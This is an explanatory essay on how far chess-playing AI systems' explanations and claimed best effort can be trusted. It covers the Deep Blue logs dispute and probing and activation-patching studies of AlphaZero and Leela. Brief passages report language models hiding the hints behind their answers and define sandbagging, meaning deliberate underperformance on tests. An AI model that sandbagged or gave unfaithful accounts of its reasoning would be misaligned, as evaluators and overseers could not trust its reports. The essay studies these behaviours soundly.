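# Can a chess-playing AI's account of its own moves be trusted?

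## What a chess program can say about its play, and what would make it true

IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997, and free software now plays far better than any person. For most of the history of computer chess, programs gave a move and perhaps a number beside it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write about their play. When asked for a move, they usually add a few sentences on why it is good, and they will also describe how the game went if asked.

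This output contains two kinds of claim. A *stated reason* is a system's explanation, given before or after moving, of why it chose the move, such as "the knight attacks the king and the rook". A *claim of best effort* is that the system played as well as it could. This second claim often goes unstated, because researchers who estimate a model's playing strength from its games normally assume it.

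Chess suits the study of a program's claims about its play because the whole position is visible, a computer can list every legal move, and an engine can grade the move independently (Parfenova, 2026, *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*). An *engine* is a program such as Stockfish that searches possible continuations and scores the positions it reaches. The reasons and effort behind a move are harder to determine, and how hard depends a good deal on the type of program.

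### How programs arrive at a move

A conventional engine examines each of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, then scores the positions at the end. It picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the program searches one half-move deep, then two, then three. The tree of moves soon grows too large to search in full, so Stockfish drops unpromising branches and follows forcing moves, such as checks, further than the rest. At depth 50, version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per half-move out of the 20 to 40 usually available, and it sometimes misses a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would have found. The search produces a move, a score and a *principal variation*, which is the sequence of best moves it found for both sides. The principal variation is the closest thing an engine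 has to a stated reason, and it comes from the same search that chose the move.

Chess neural networks learn to judge positions and moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) calls the part that produces the probabilities the "policy head" and the part that produces the estimate the "value head". The probabilities and the estimate guide a search through simulated continuations, and the program then plays the move that the search visited most (*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, 2020). Some networks play without a search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a network of 270 million parameters that reached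 a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. A network used this way leaves no list of lines it examined, so researchers have to look inside it, with linear probes (simple classifiers that test whether its internal state carries a given concept) or activation patching (replacing part of that state with the state from another input, to see whether the output changes).

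A general language model has no chess machinery. It writes text a fragment at a time, so somebody has to turn the position into text and extract the move from the reply. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, sent models the position in FEN, a one-line text code, and asked for the strongest move with a short justification. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, let the model retrieve the board, list the legal moves or submit a move, with at most ten exchanges per turn. Nothing in the model guarantees a legal move. GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting proposed illegal moves in 33.8% of the positions that Pleiss and colleagues tried, though a third of those positions were random arrangements of pieces. The model may give its reason in a *chain of thought*, which it writes before its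 answer, or in a *post-hoc explanation*, which it writes after the choice. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that either reflects real introspection, because the model produces explanations by the same process as its answers and has no access to information about that process.

### Plausible, faithful and correct

Take a simple position. White has a king on g1, a knight on d5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on c8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's move. In FEN:

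`2r3k1/5ppp/8/3N4/8/8/5PPP/6K1 w - - 0 1`

The best move is Ne7+, which checks the king and attacks the rook. Nothing can capture the knight. The king must move to f8 or h8, and White then takes the rook and is a knight ahead. The move also stops Black's threat of checkmate with Rc1.

A move is *correct* when an engine or a puzzle's solution confirms it as best or near best, so Ne7+ is correct no matter who plays it or why. An explanation is *plausible* when it sounds right to a reader, and *faithful* when it reports what led the system to its choice. The distinction between plausible and faithful follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a position paper that much of the later research relies on.

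A small search program might play Ne7+ because the line that wins the rook scored highest of all those it examined. If it then prints, "The knight attacks the king and the rook, so White wins the rook," that account is plausible and faithful, though slightly compressed.

A much cruder program could list the moves that give check in alphabetical order and play the first. In this position the checks are Ne7+ and Nf6+, so it would also play Ne7+. If its programmer has added a module that writes chess commentary, it may print exactly the same sentence about the king and the rook. That sentence is true of the position, and a grandmaster would accept it, but it is unfaithful because the rook played no part in the choice. The faithful account would be "this was the first check on the list", though few readers would find that a convincing reason for a chess move.

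"This is checkmate" would be a false account of Ne7+, because the king can move to f8. But it would still be a faithful account if a language model chose the move because something in its computation wrongly classified the position as mate. Similarly, if the alphabetical program took the last check on its list, it would play Nf6+, which loses the knight to the g-pawn. The move would be wrong, but "it was the last check on the list" would still be a faithful account of why the program played it.

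Researchers disagree about whether an accurate report of a bad reason counts as a faithful explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be sound reasoning, causally relevant to the answer and complete about the relevant causes, so a bad reason fails even if it is accurately reported. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that a model can give a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. The looser sense is more useful for chess because it lets us say that a program blundered and that its explanation correctly identified why.

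An outsider could not catch the alphabetical program by asking strong players to rate its explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who don't can only say whether it convinces them. Checking that an engine approves of the move would not catch the program either.

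Changing the position works better. If the black rook is on b8 instead of c8, Ne7+ no longer attacks it. The check is now a serious error, because Black's king goes to f8 and attacks the knight while the rook threatens mate on b1, and White cannot meet both threats. A program that chose Ne7+ to win the rook should now play something else. The alphabetical program still plays Ne7+. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) bases its definition on the same idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does on related inputs.

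The test is better at exposing a bad account than at confirming a good one. Jacovi and Goldberg say the same of comparisons between similar inputs. If the program changes its move, that suggests the rook's square mattered, but not why. The program may have chosen the original move to win material, or only to remove the piece that was threatening mate. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can answer differently when given the same input twice, and that a change of spacing or punctuation can alter its answer, so one changed move could be noise. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and the substitute measures rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

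The alphabetical program is made up, but real models also give plausible, unfaithful explanations. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers inserted a suggested answer into a question. Models usually adopted the suggestion and wrote out a derivation that led to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Parfenova concludes from her chess puzzles that plausible language, consistency with the model's own move and correctness are distinct properties.

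Even a good explanation of a move will leave out most of the process that produced it. In its match with Stockfish, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second at a minute a move, or nearly five million positions for each decision. Stockfish, at 70 million a second, searched about four billion. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore stop judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, and ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. This seems right for chess, where "it wins the rook" can be a fair summary of a very large search.

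### Measuring how good a move was

The quality of the move itself is much easier to check. Engines express their evaluations in *centipawns*, hundredths of a pawn, so that +300 traditionally meant an advantage worth three pawns. The centipawn loss of a move is the amount by which it worsens the evaluation for the player who made it. Pleiss and colleagues compute it as

centipawn loss = min(max(0, evaluation before − evaluation after), 1000)

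The best move has a loss of 0, and the maximum loss is 1,000. As a rough guide, they treat a loss under 10 as equal to the engine's own choice, 10 to 50 as a minor inaccuracy, 50 to 100 as a noticeable mistake, and anything far above 100 as a blunder.

Averages of this number need careful reading because Pleiss and colleagues count an illegal move as a loss of the full 1,000. Partly for that reason, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning averaged 463.5 and did worse than random legal play everywhere except in well-known opening positions. Without the illegal moves, its average loss in those openings was about 26, roughly a quarter of the loss from random moves.

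A centipawn is also worth more in some positions than in others. Lichess, on its page about accuracy scores, observes that a loss of 300 is a disaster in a level game and nearly irrelevant in one that is already won or lost. The site therefore converts evaluations into winning chances:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that an engine evaluates the earlier knight position at +500 for White, but at −200 if White misses the fork and plays h3, a quiet pawn move that only stops the mate. For +500, the exponent is −0.00368208 × 500, or −1.841, and exp(−1.841) is 0.159. Dividing 2 by 1.159 gives 1.726. Subtracting 1, multiplying by 50 and adding 50 gives a winning chance of 86.3%. The same steps for −200 give 32.4%. The other two rows of the table apply the formula to a loss of 300 in a level game and in a won game.

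| Illustrative case | Evaluation before and after | Centipawn loss | Win% before and after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h3 instead of Ne7+ | +500, −200 | 700 | 86.3, 32.4 | 53.9 |
| Slip in a level game | 0, −300 | 300 | 50.0, 24.9 | 25.1 |
| Slip in a won game | +900, +600 | 300 | 96.5, 90.1 | 6.4 |

Kolasani and colleagues call a fall of 30 points or more a blunder, 20 or more a mistake and 10 or more an inaccuracy. By those cutoffs, h3 is a blunder but the slip in the level game is only a mistake, although Lichess's page uses that slip as its example of a major blunder. The labels are conventions, so "blunder" may mean different things in different reports.

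The units vary too. Stockfish now scales its evaluation so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and zero means an almost certain draw. Lichess fitted its curve to games between players rated about 2300, and gives 59% for +100 centipawns and 50% for zero. Its percentage therefore behaves like an expected score, with a draw counted as half a win. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, average centipawn loss is also specific to the engine used to measure it.

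For strength over many games the usual measure is the *Elo rating*, which estimates a player's strength from results against rated opponents. The expected score against an opponent is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

so a player rated 400 points higher should take about 0.91 of a point per game. Kolasani and colleagues ran the formula backwards. They had language models play an engine set to known ratings, then looked for the rating at which the expected points matched the points scored. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, came out at about 758. They anchored that figure to the site chess.com, so it is not on the same scale as the 2895 that the searchless network earned on Lichess. (The gap is wide enough that nobody need worry about which player is stronger.)

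### Three readings of "I played my best"

Suppose a system outputs "I played my best" after a game. This could mean that its moves were good by an engine's standard, that they were as good as the system can produce, or that the system was trying. An engine by itself can check only the first claim.

It needs only the moves of the game for that, but the answer still requires some interpretation. Lichess warns that a very high accuracy score may just mean that the opponent played badly, and that Stockfish cannot measure how difficult a move was to find. Ne7+ earns full marks in the position above, though a beginner who had just learned about forks would also find it.

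Finding out whether a system could have produced better moves requires running it again under other conditions. Using any method meant to bring out a model's best performance is called *elicitation*, and its effect can be large. When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate, its average centipawn loss fell by 72%, from 463.5 to roughly 128. Kolasani and colleagues played OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, against an opponent that moves at random. It scored 73% when it had to request the board and the list of legal moves, and 97% when the prompt contained them. Each score comes from 30 games, so small differences mean little, but this one is 24 percentage points.

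No set-up was best for every model, either. Removing the list of legal moves raised o4-mini's score to 87% but cut that of xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 62% to 37%. An engine can grade the moves in each run, and a better run proves that the earlier one was not the system's best. Failing to find a better run is much weaker evidence that a run was the best, since an untried prompt or setting might improve on it. Settings also affect how well engines play, though less strongly. Stockfish plays better with more time, and a little worse if the user asks it to rank several candidate moves instead of giving one.

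A chess program can loosely be said to be "trying" if nothing in the system steers it away from better moves that it could have made under the same conditions. With a conventional engine, you can mostly check this by reading the settings. Dragon, the engine that Kolasani and colleagues used as an opponent, has skill levels from 1 to 25. At level 1 it plays at a rating of about 250, and whoever chose that level intended it to make bad moves.

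A language model has no such setting to read. It might play h3 in the knight position because it cannot see the fork, because the prompt confused it, or because it is *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming on a test). On the illustrative figures above, the engine scores h3 as a loss of 700 centipawns whatever the reason. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that imitates human players of different strengths to show that a model can know more than its weak moves suggest.

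## Deep Blue in 1997 and the dispute over its logs

Deep Blue was a conventional chess engine running on very unusual hardware. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes a 32-node IBM supercomputer with 512 purpose-built chess chips, which together evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second. In May 1997 it played six games in New York against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Kasparov won the first and lost the second. After the third, a draw, he suggested that human players might have been making moves for the machine. Much of the argument since then has been about Deep Blue's logs, the printed record of its searches.

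### The moves Kasparov did not believe

This was the position in game 2 before White's 36th move, with Deep Blue playing White:

`r1r1q1k1/6p1/p2b1p1p/1p1PpP2/PPp5/2P4P/R1B2QP1/R5K1 w - - 0 36`

The obvious move was 36.Qb6, which attacks a bishop and prepares to win pawns. According to The Independent's chess column, everyone expected it. White would win two pawns after 36...Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6, but 38...e4 would then make Black's pieces somewhat more active. Deep Blue instead traded pawns with 36.axb5 axb5 and played 37.Be4, using its bishop to block the pawn that Black wanted to advance.

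Kasparov resigned after White's 45th move. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check, which means checking the king endlessly. He did not understand how a machine that found 37.Be4, a move he thought only the best players in the world would find, could also miss an "easy" draw. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that Kasparov missed the draw too. They say that Deep Blue searched deeply enough to find the merits of 37.Be4, but that the draw lay a few half-moves beyond its search depth.

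Kasparov's longtime aide, Mig Greengard, told the radio producer Foo (2014) in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* that Kasparov would have looked for such a mistake from a human opponent but gave the computer the benefit of the doubt. In the previous section's terms, Kasparov was relying on a claim of best effort, although the machine had never made one.

### What Kasparov asked for and what he got

On the last day of the match, Kasparov again asked for printouts of Deep Blue's searches, above all for game 2, according to the Washington Post report *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*. IBM had agreed the day before to place a copy of the logs with a neutral party. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, denied that anyone had helped the computer during the games. Two weeks later, in a *Time* article that Schaeffer and Plaat quote, Kasparov wrote that he still did not have the complete printouts.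 He challenged IBM to a ten-game rematch and asked to see beforehand the logs of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral opponent, played with his representative present. IBM declined the rematch.

Several reader comments under Albert Silver's (2015) *Deep Blue's cheating move*, a ChessBase article about game 2, give a different account. They carry the name of Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster whom IBM had hired to work on Deep Blue's chess knowledge. According to these comments, IBM gave Benjamin copies of the logs in 1997 and was slow to release them, but eventually put them on its website. The comments also say that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match. This seems to conflict with the *Time* article, unless he saw some of the material and was still waiting for the rest.

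The comments give no date for the logs' release on the web. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists a forum post from June 2003 titled "Deep Blue game log - game #2", so enthusiasts were probably reading at least that log by then. IBM's refusal to release the logs therefore only delayed their publication, but the delay came at a bad time for a company accused of cheating. One reader was still claiming in 2015, in a comment on the same ChessBase article, that IBM had destroyed the logs.

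### How alpha-beta search picks a move

What the logs could prove depends on how an engine like Deep Blue searches. *Alpha-beta search* finds the best play for both sides while skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. It tracks two scores, both counted from White's side. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to.

Here is how it might go in the position above, with real moves, invented scores in centipawns and only a few of the possible replies:

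1. The program starts with 36.axb5. After the reply 36...axb5, White's best continuation is 37.Be4, which scores +80. Black can therefore hold White to 80, and beta is 80.
2. It tries the reply 36...e4. The first White continuation it examines scores +150. Black would not allow that when 36...axb5 is available, so the program skips White's other continuations. If Black has nothing better elsewhere, 36.axb5 is worth +80, and alpha becomes 80.
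3. It turns to 36.Qb6. The reply 36...Bc7 is poor for Black and scores +200.
4. The reply 36...Rd8 holds White to +60. That is already worse for White than 36.axb5, so the program drops 36.Qb6 without looking at Black's remaining replies.

The program plays 36.axb5. It doesn't calculate the exact value of 36.Qb6, only that Black can hold it to 60 or less. That is enough to reject 36.Qb6, because the replies the program skipped could not have raised that limit.

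With 35 legal moves in every position, a full search four half-moves deep ends in 35⁴ = 1,500,625 positions. If the program tries the best moves first, alpha-beta reaches the same score by evaluating only 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449 of them.

Programs that deepen their search step by step usually begin each step with a narrow range around the last score, on the assumption that the next will be close to it. If the favoured move scores below that range, programmers say the search has "failed low". This shows that the move is worse than expected but not by how much, so a well-designed program spends more time searching.

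Schaeffer and Plaat say that in game 2 Deep Blue's original choice, Qb6, failed low and the principal variation changed numerous times. They say the machine spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of its usual three, which at 200 million positions a second is around 180 billion positions. They attach this long think to 37.Be4, whereas The Independent and Albert Silver discuss Qb6 as the alternative to 36.axb5, one move earlier. The queen could have gone to b6 on either turn, so both accounts may be right. A log that records times can show which move took the 15 minutes.

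### What a log line records

Albert Silver's article includes a line of output from Komodo 8, a much later engine, for the position before move 36. Slightly rearranged and cut short, it reads:

`depth 29 | +0.84 | 2 min 15 s | 686 million positions | 36.axb5 axb5 37.Be4 Qd8 38.Kh2 Rcb8`

Komodo had searched to a nominal depth of 29 half-moves and scored the position as 84 centipawns in White's favor. The moves at the end are the principal variation, and the engine would have played the first of them if its search had been stopped there. A log is a long series of such lines, so a reader can see how the engine's preferred move changes.

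The score and moves in the log line come from the search that chose the move, so the line is a trace of the computation. No separate process justifies the move afterward. A programmer can still make a mistake in the code that prints the log, but an unaltered log from working software is faithful about what it does record.

Deep Blue's logs are hard to read, though. Benjamin told ChessBase's readers that none of them would understand the logs, and that even the programmers could use only some of the information. Even the search depth can be hard to interpret. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, one contributor takes the entry "9(6)" to mean 15 half-moves, not counting the extra depth that the machine gave to critical lines. The 2002 paper by the machine's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, gives 12.2 half-moves as the average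 depth to which it searched every line. A single entry can differ from the average, but the contributor may also have been wrong to add the two numbers.

Units can also mislead readers. In the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, Dann Corbit posted a later engine's record for the position before 37.Be4. It gives about 27.7 billion positions and a time of 1,537,202. If the time is in seconds, the engine ran for nearly 18 days at only 18,000 positions a second, so the unit is probably smaller.

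### What the log leaves out

The biggest omission is the reasoning behind the scores. An evaluation function adds up many features of a position, such as material, king safety and pawn placement, but a line like Komodo's shows only the total. It doesn't show how much of the 84 came from the bishop on e4, or why the programmers gave that feature its weight.

People had worked on Deep Blue's evaluation weights for a long time. Campbell told AI Business in *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that for the rematch the team put much more knowledge about good and bad positions into the special-purpose hardware. Benjamin worked on that knowledge full-time from August 1996. Schaeffer and Plaat add that Gerry Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a backgammon program, used his neural-network methods to help tune the evaluation.

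Deep Blue's decision to play Be4 instead of Qb6 has been described in very different ways. In *Time*, Kasparov credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger". Schaeffer and Plaat say that its search found compensation for Black after Qb6, and that Be4 kept the material gains without giving Black that compensation. Their description is closer to the computation, but it doesn't explain why the compensation outweighed the pawns. That depended on the evaluation function and how people had tuned it.

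The log also contains little information about rejected moves. In the worked example, the program dropped 36.Qb6 after finding one good reply. Even a detailed log could record only that the move was worth at most 60, because the program never calculated its exact value.

Engines usually begin a game from an opening book, a stored list of moves prepared in advance, and play those moves without any search. In game 6 Kasparov played 7...h6, which allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight with 8.Nxe6, and he lost in 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order. In a later statement, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Kasparov says he knew about the sacrifice but expected a computer to retreat the knight, because machines did not give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. Deep Blue took on e6 immediately, and he concluded that the team had already added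 the move to the book. If he is right, the accurate explanation of 8.Nxe6 is that it was in the book, and the chess reasons for it were those of whoever put it there.

### The odd move in game 1

Deep Blue was already losing game 1 when it played 44...Rd1, a rook move that ended any chance of holding out, and it lost a move later. Campbell told Foo that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched to a different one at the last second. He attributed the switch to a bug that made it play a random move. He had also told the story to the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Coldewey adds in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* that the engineers thought they had already fixed the bug.

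Other people saw more in the move. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out its logic. Nate Silver, quoted in Boyd (2015), argues that Kasparov took the strange play for "a sign of superior intelligence" and that it shook his confidence.

The evidence for the bug is Campbell's word. There is little reason to doubt him, since he helped build the machine and his explanation doesn't make it look better. The bug's effect on Kasparov is less certain, and Campbell offered his version of it only as a theory. Greengard, speaking with Kasparov's permission, told Foo that Kasparov calls the idea ridiculous and says the move had no influence on his later play. Greengard thought the real shock came in game 2, when the machine didn't take the bait.

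People retelling the story have since confused the two games. In *Wired*, Finley links grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's remark about "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead" to the bug in game 1. Albert Silver links it to game 2, which must be right because Deep Blue was not ahead at the end of game 1.

The bug also seems to conflict with Benjamin's comments on the logs, which say that every move Deep Blue played appears as the principal variation just before the machine played it. If Campbell is right about the last-second switch, the log of game 1 should contain an exception. Perhaps Benjamin was speaking loosely, or had only the disputed moves in mind. The bug may also have overwritten the principal variation before the program printed it. In that case, the log would show 44...Rd1 as the preferred move, and a reader could not tell from it that no search had recommended the move.

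### Checking a log by running the program again

The natural way to test a log is to give the program the same position and see whether it produces the same lines. If Deep Blue had again abandoned Qb6 after a long search, without human help, that would have been strong evidence that it didn't need a grandmaster's help in game 2.

Nobody has published such a test, and other programs are a poor substitute. In 1997 grandmaster John Nunn noted that most computers, including the commercial engines Fritz and Hiarcs, immediately went for the pawns. By 2015, Albert Silver had found that Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8 all preferred 36.axb5. The first result seems to support the accusation that IBM cheated and the second to weaken it, but neither involves Deep Blue. The later engines' choice does show that the move was sound.

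Komodo's analysis also makes 36.axb5 look less miraculous. It showed that White could play 36.Qb6 and still keep control by following it with 37.Be4. Komodo scored that line at +0.97, against +0.84 for 36.axb5. The searches went to slightly different depths, so the scores don't prove that 36.Qb6 was better, but they do suggest that the most suspicious move of the match was one of two good options.

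A proper rerun needs the version of the program that played the game, and Benjamin's comments confirm that the team made changes between games, as the rules allowed. It also needs the same settings and thinking time, and ideally anything the program had kept in memory from earlier moves. Even then, a machine with hundreds of chips working in parallel may not repeat itself exactly. If one processor finishes slightly earlier, the others receive a new score sooner and skip different lines. One mismatch would therefore prove little, but repeated runs that settled on 36.axb5 would be fairly convincing. IBM retired Deep Blue within months, so this could no longer be tried on the original machine.

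Without a rerun, trusting the log means trusting the people who kept it. One ChessBase reader objected to Benjamin that IBM could have added the right principal variations before printing. Giving a copy to a neutral party straight after each game would have made later editing much harder, but it would not have exposed interference during play. If the search was switching between Qb6 and axb5 and an operator stopped it while axb5 was ranked first, every line of the log would be genuine even though a human had picked the move. Ruling that out would require checking the stopping time against the program's own rules, or having a witness in the room, which is roughly what Kasparov asked for in his rematch proposal.

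There is no positive evidence that anyone did this. Schaeffer and Plaat, who watched the games in New York, thought the long search was enough to explain the move. Kasparov later softened his position. He went back over the games with modern engines while working on his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), and said afterwards that he respected the Deep Blue team more but thought less of the chess, both his own and the machine's.

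## Finding the reasons for a move inside AlphaZero and Leela

A neural network that plays from its move probabilities keeps no log like Deep Blue's. Whatever led to the move is somewhere in its *activations*, the unlabeled numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers have studied AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, to work out what the activations stand for and which of them affect the move. Neither program states reasons for its moves, so there are none to check, but the studies show what evidence about the real cause of a move looks like.

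### Reading human concepts out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so nobody taught it ideas like "king safety". *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* tested whether its network had developed something equivalent. The researchers, who included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used *linear probes*, which require concepts that a computer can calculate for any position. One simple concept is whether the side to move has both bishops. Others came from the code of Stockfish 8, which calculates separate scores for features such as mobility, threats and king safety.

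After each main block of layers, AlphaZero's network holds 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board. A probe multiplies each activation z by a weight w and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The researchers fitted the weights and the constant b on up to 100,000 positions from human games, so that the estimate came as close as possible to the concept's true value. For yes-or-no concepts, they converted the sum into a probability. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero. They kept the probe simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept on its own, and its success would then be poor evidence about AlphaZero.

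They scored each probe on 30,000 new positions. For numerical concepts the score was

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

so a perfect probe gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. They also trained probes on the raw input, to see what the network's own computation had added, and on random numbers, to check that a probe could not fit just anything.

Probes could detect many human concepts in the network. The probe for Stockfish 8's overall evaluation reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Another probe estimated whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy rose throughout the network. The researchers took this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search. Threats in general were easiest to detect in an early layer and then became much harder. Later layers may use that information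 and discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes could barely detect some concepts in any layer, and many of these were about pawns.

Training ran for a million steps, and many concepts began to appear at around step 32,000. The researchers also tried to predict the network's evaluation from a handful of human concepts. Material started to matter in these predictions at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from step 32,000. Before he saw any of these results, Kramnik had looked at samples of games between different versions of the network. He thought the version from step 16,000 valued the pieces crudely and the one from step 32,000 valued them well. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

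Some of the probes' mistakes reflected a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Among the worst errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation were 12 positions where the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture like that because Stockfish's search will play out the exchange. Accounting for the capture matters more in AlphaZero's network.

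### Why a readable concept may play no part in the move

Suppose the alphabetical program from the first section, which plays the first check on its list, also displays the material balance. A probe of the program's memory would read the balance perfectly, even though the program doesn't use it to choose its move.

The AlphaZero study acknowledges that its probes measure correlation, so the network may contain something that tends to accompany the human concept rather than the concept itself. A high score also doesn't always show that the network has learned anything. For example, a probe can read each side's piece count from any layer at any point in training, because that information is already in the input.

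Changing the position, as with Black's rook in the first section, is a better test of whether a network uses a concept, but it can be hard to change only one concept at a time. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Researchers can instead alter the network's activations directly, but this may produce a combination that no real position would, and the network's output may be nonsense.

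### Activation patching in Leela

*Activation patching* reduces that risk by taking the new activations from another, very similar position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applies it to Leela's network, run without search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so a researcher can change one square's activations and leave the rest alone.

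In the paper's main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6 (move one), Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn (move two), and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 (move three). If Leela's network plays the knight move because of the mate, its activations on h4 should affect the choice, even though no piece moves there until move three.

The team did not expect look-ahead in every position, so they looked for puzzles that would be hard to solve without it. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and filtered them using the full Leela network, which has 109 million parameters, and a tiny version with 390,000. They dropped any puzzle in which the tiny network gave more than 10% probability to one of the solver's moves, and kept only those in which the full network gave at least 50% to each of those moves. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious.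 About 22,500 puzzles were left.

For each puzzle they then made a "corrupted" version by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. The change had to ruin the winning move, bring Leela's probability for it below 10%, and alter the tiny network's move probabilities as little as possible. The last condition was meant to exclude obvious changes, such as a new pawn attacking the square where the knight lands.

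The patching itself is simple. The researchers ran the network on the original puzzle, but at one layer they replaced the activations on one square with those from the corrupted version. They let the remaining layers run as usual and recorded how far the winning move had fallen in log odds, where

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

and p is the move's probability. A move at 50% has log odds of 0.

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the effect of patching other squares, excluding the one where the first move lands and the one they had corrupted, since both were bound to matter. Patching the most sensitive remaining square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, or from 50% to about 37%.

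They also found a route by which the information could reach the first move. Leela has 360 attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often linked the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that one link to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a bigger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together.

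Finally, they trained a probe to predict the square where the third move would land, given the square where the first landed. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned. The study therefore provides both kinds of evidence: the third move can be read from the activations, and disturbing the activations on its square changes the network's choice.

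The result applies to a narrow set of positions, though. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the two moves land on different squares, and removing the special link in layer 12 even had less effect there than removing all the other links.

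Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found the same dependence on the type of puzzle. He extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square mattered in most types of puzzle he tried, but its effect was barely visible in some. A probe could identify the seventh move's square better than chance, but with low accuracy, and the seventh move seemed to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

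Cruz's probes found information about the opponent's moves in the network, but it is uncertain whether the network uses it. Patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the solver's moves. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same thing and were not sure why. They suggested that the opponent's replies may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Cruz adds that patching can miss information that reaches the output indirectly.

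### Does Leela look ahead or recognise long patterns?

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post by p.b. (2024) on the forum LessWrong, questions whether this is an algorithm for looking ahead. It argues that the network could have memorised patterns that span several moves. A pattern for the knight sacrifice would require that a rook can reach h4. The activations on h4 would then matter, and a probe could read the rook move from them, even if the network were not looking ahead.

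The post tests this with the network's other output, its estimate of the chances of winning, drawing and losing. If the network finds the first move of a forced mate because it has worked out the mate, it should also give White a very high chance of winning. For test positions, p.b. collected 193,704 chess compositions, which are artificial problems designed to be hard to guess. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. kept the 1,895 with only one winning move.

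Leela's network found the first move in slightly more than half of the mating problems. But its average winning probability was only around 40% in those it solved, whether the mate was short or long, and around 30% in those it failed. It also found the first move more often when the mate was longer, although longer mates are normally harder to calculate. When White was far enough behind in material, the average winning probability fell to about zero even though Leela had picked the winning move.

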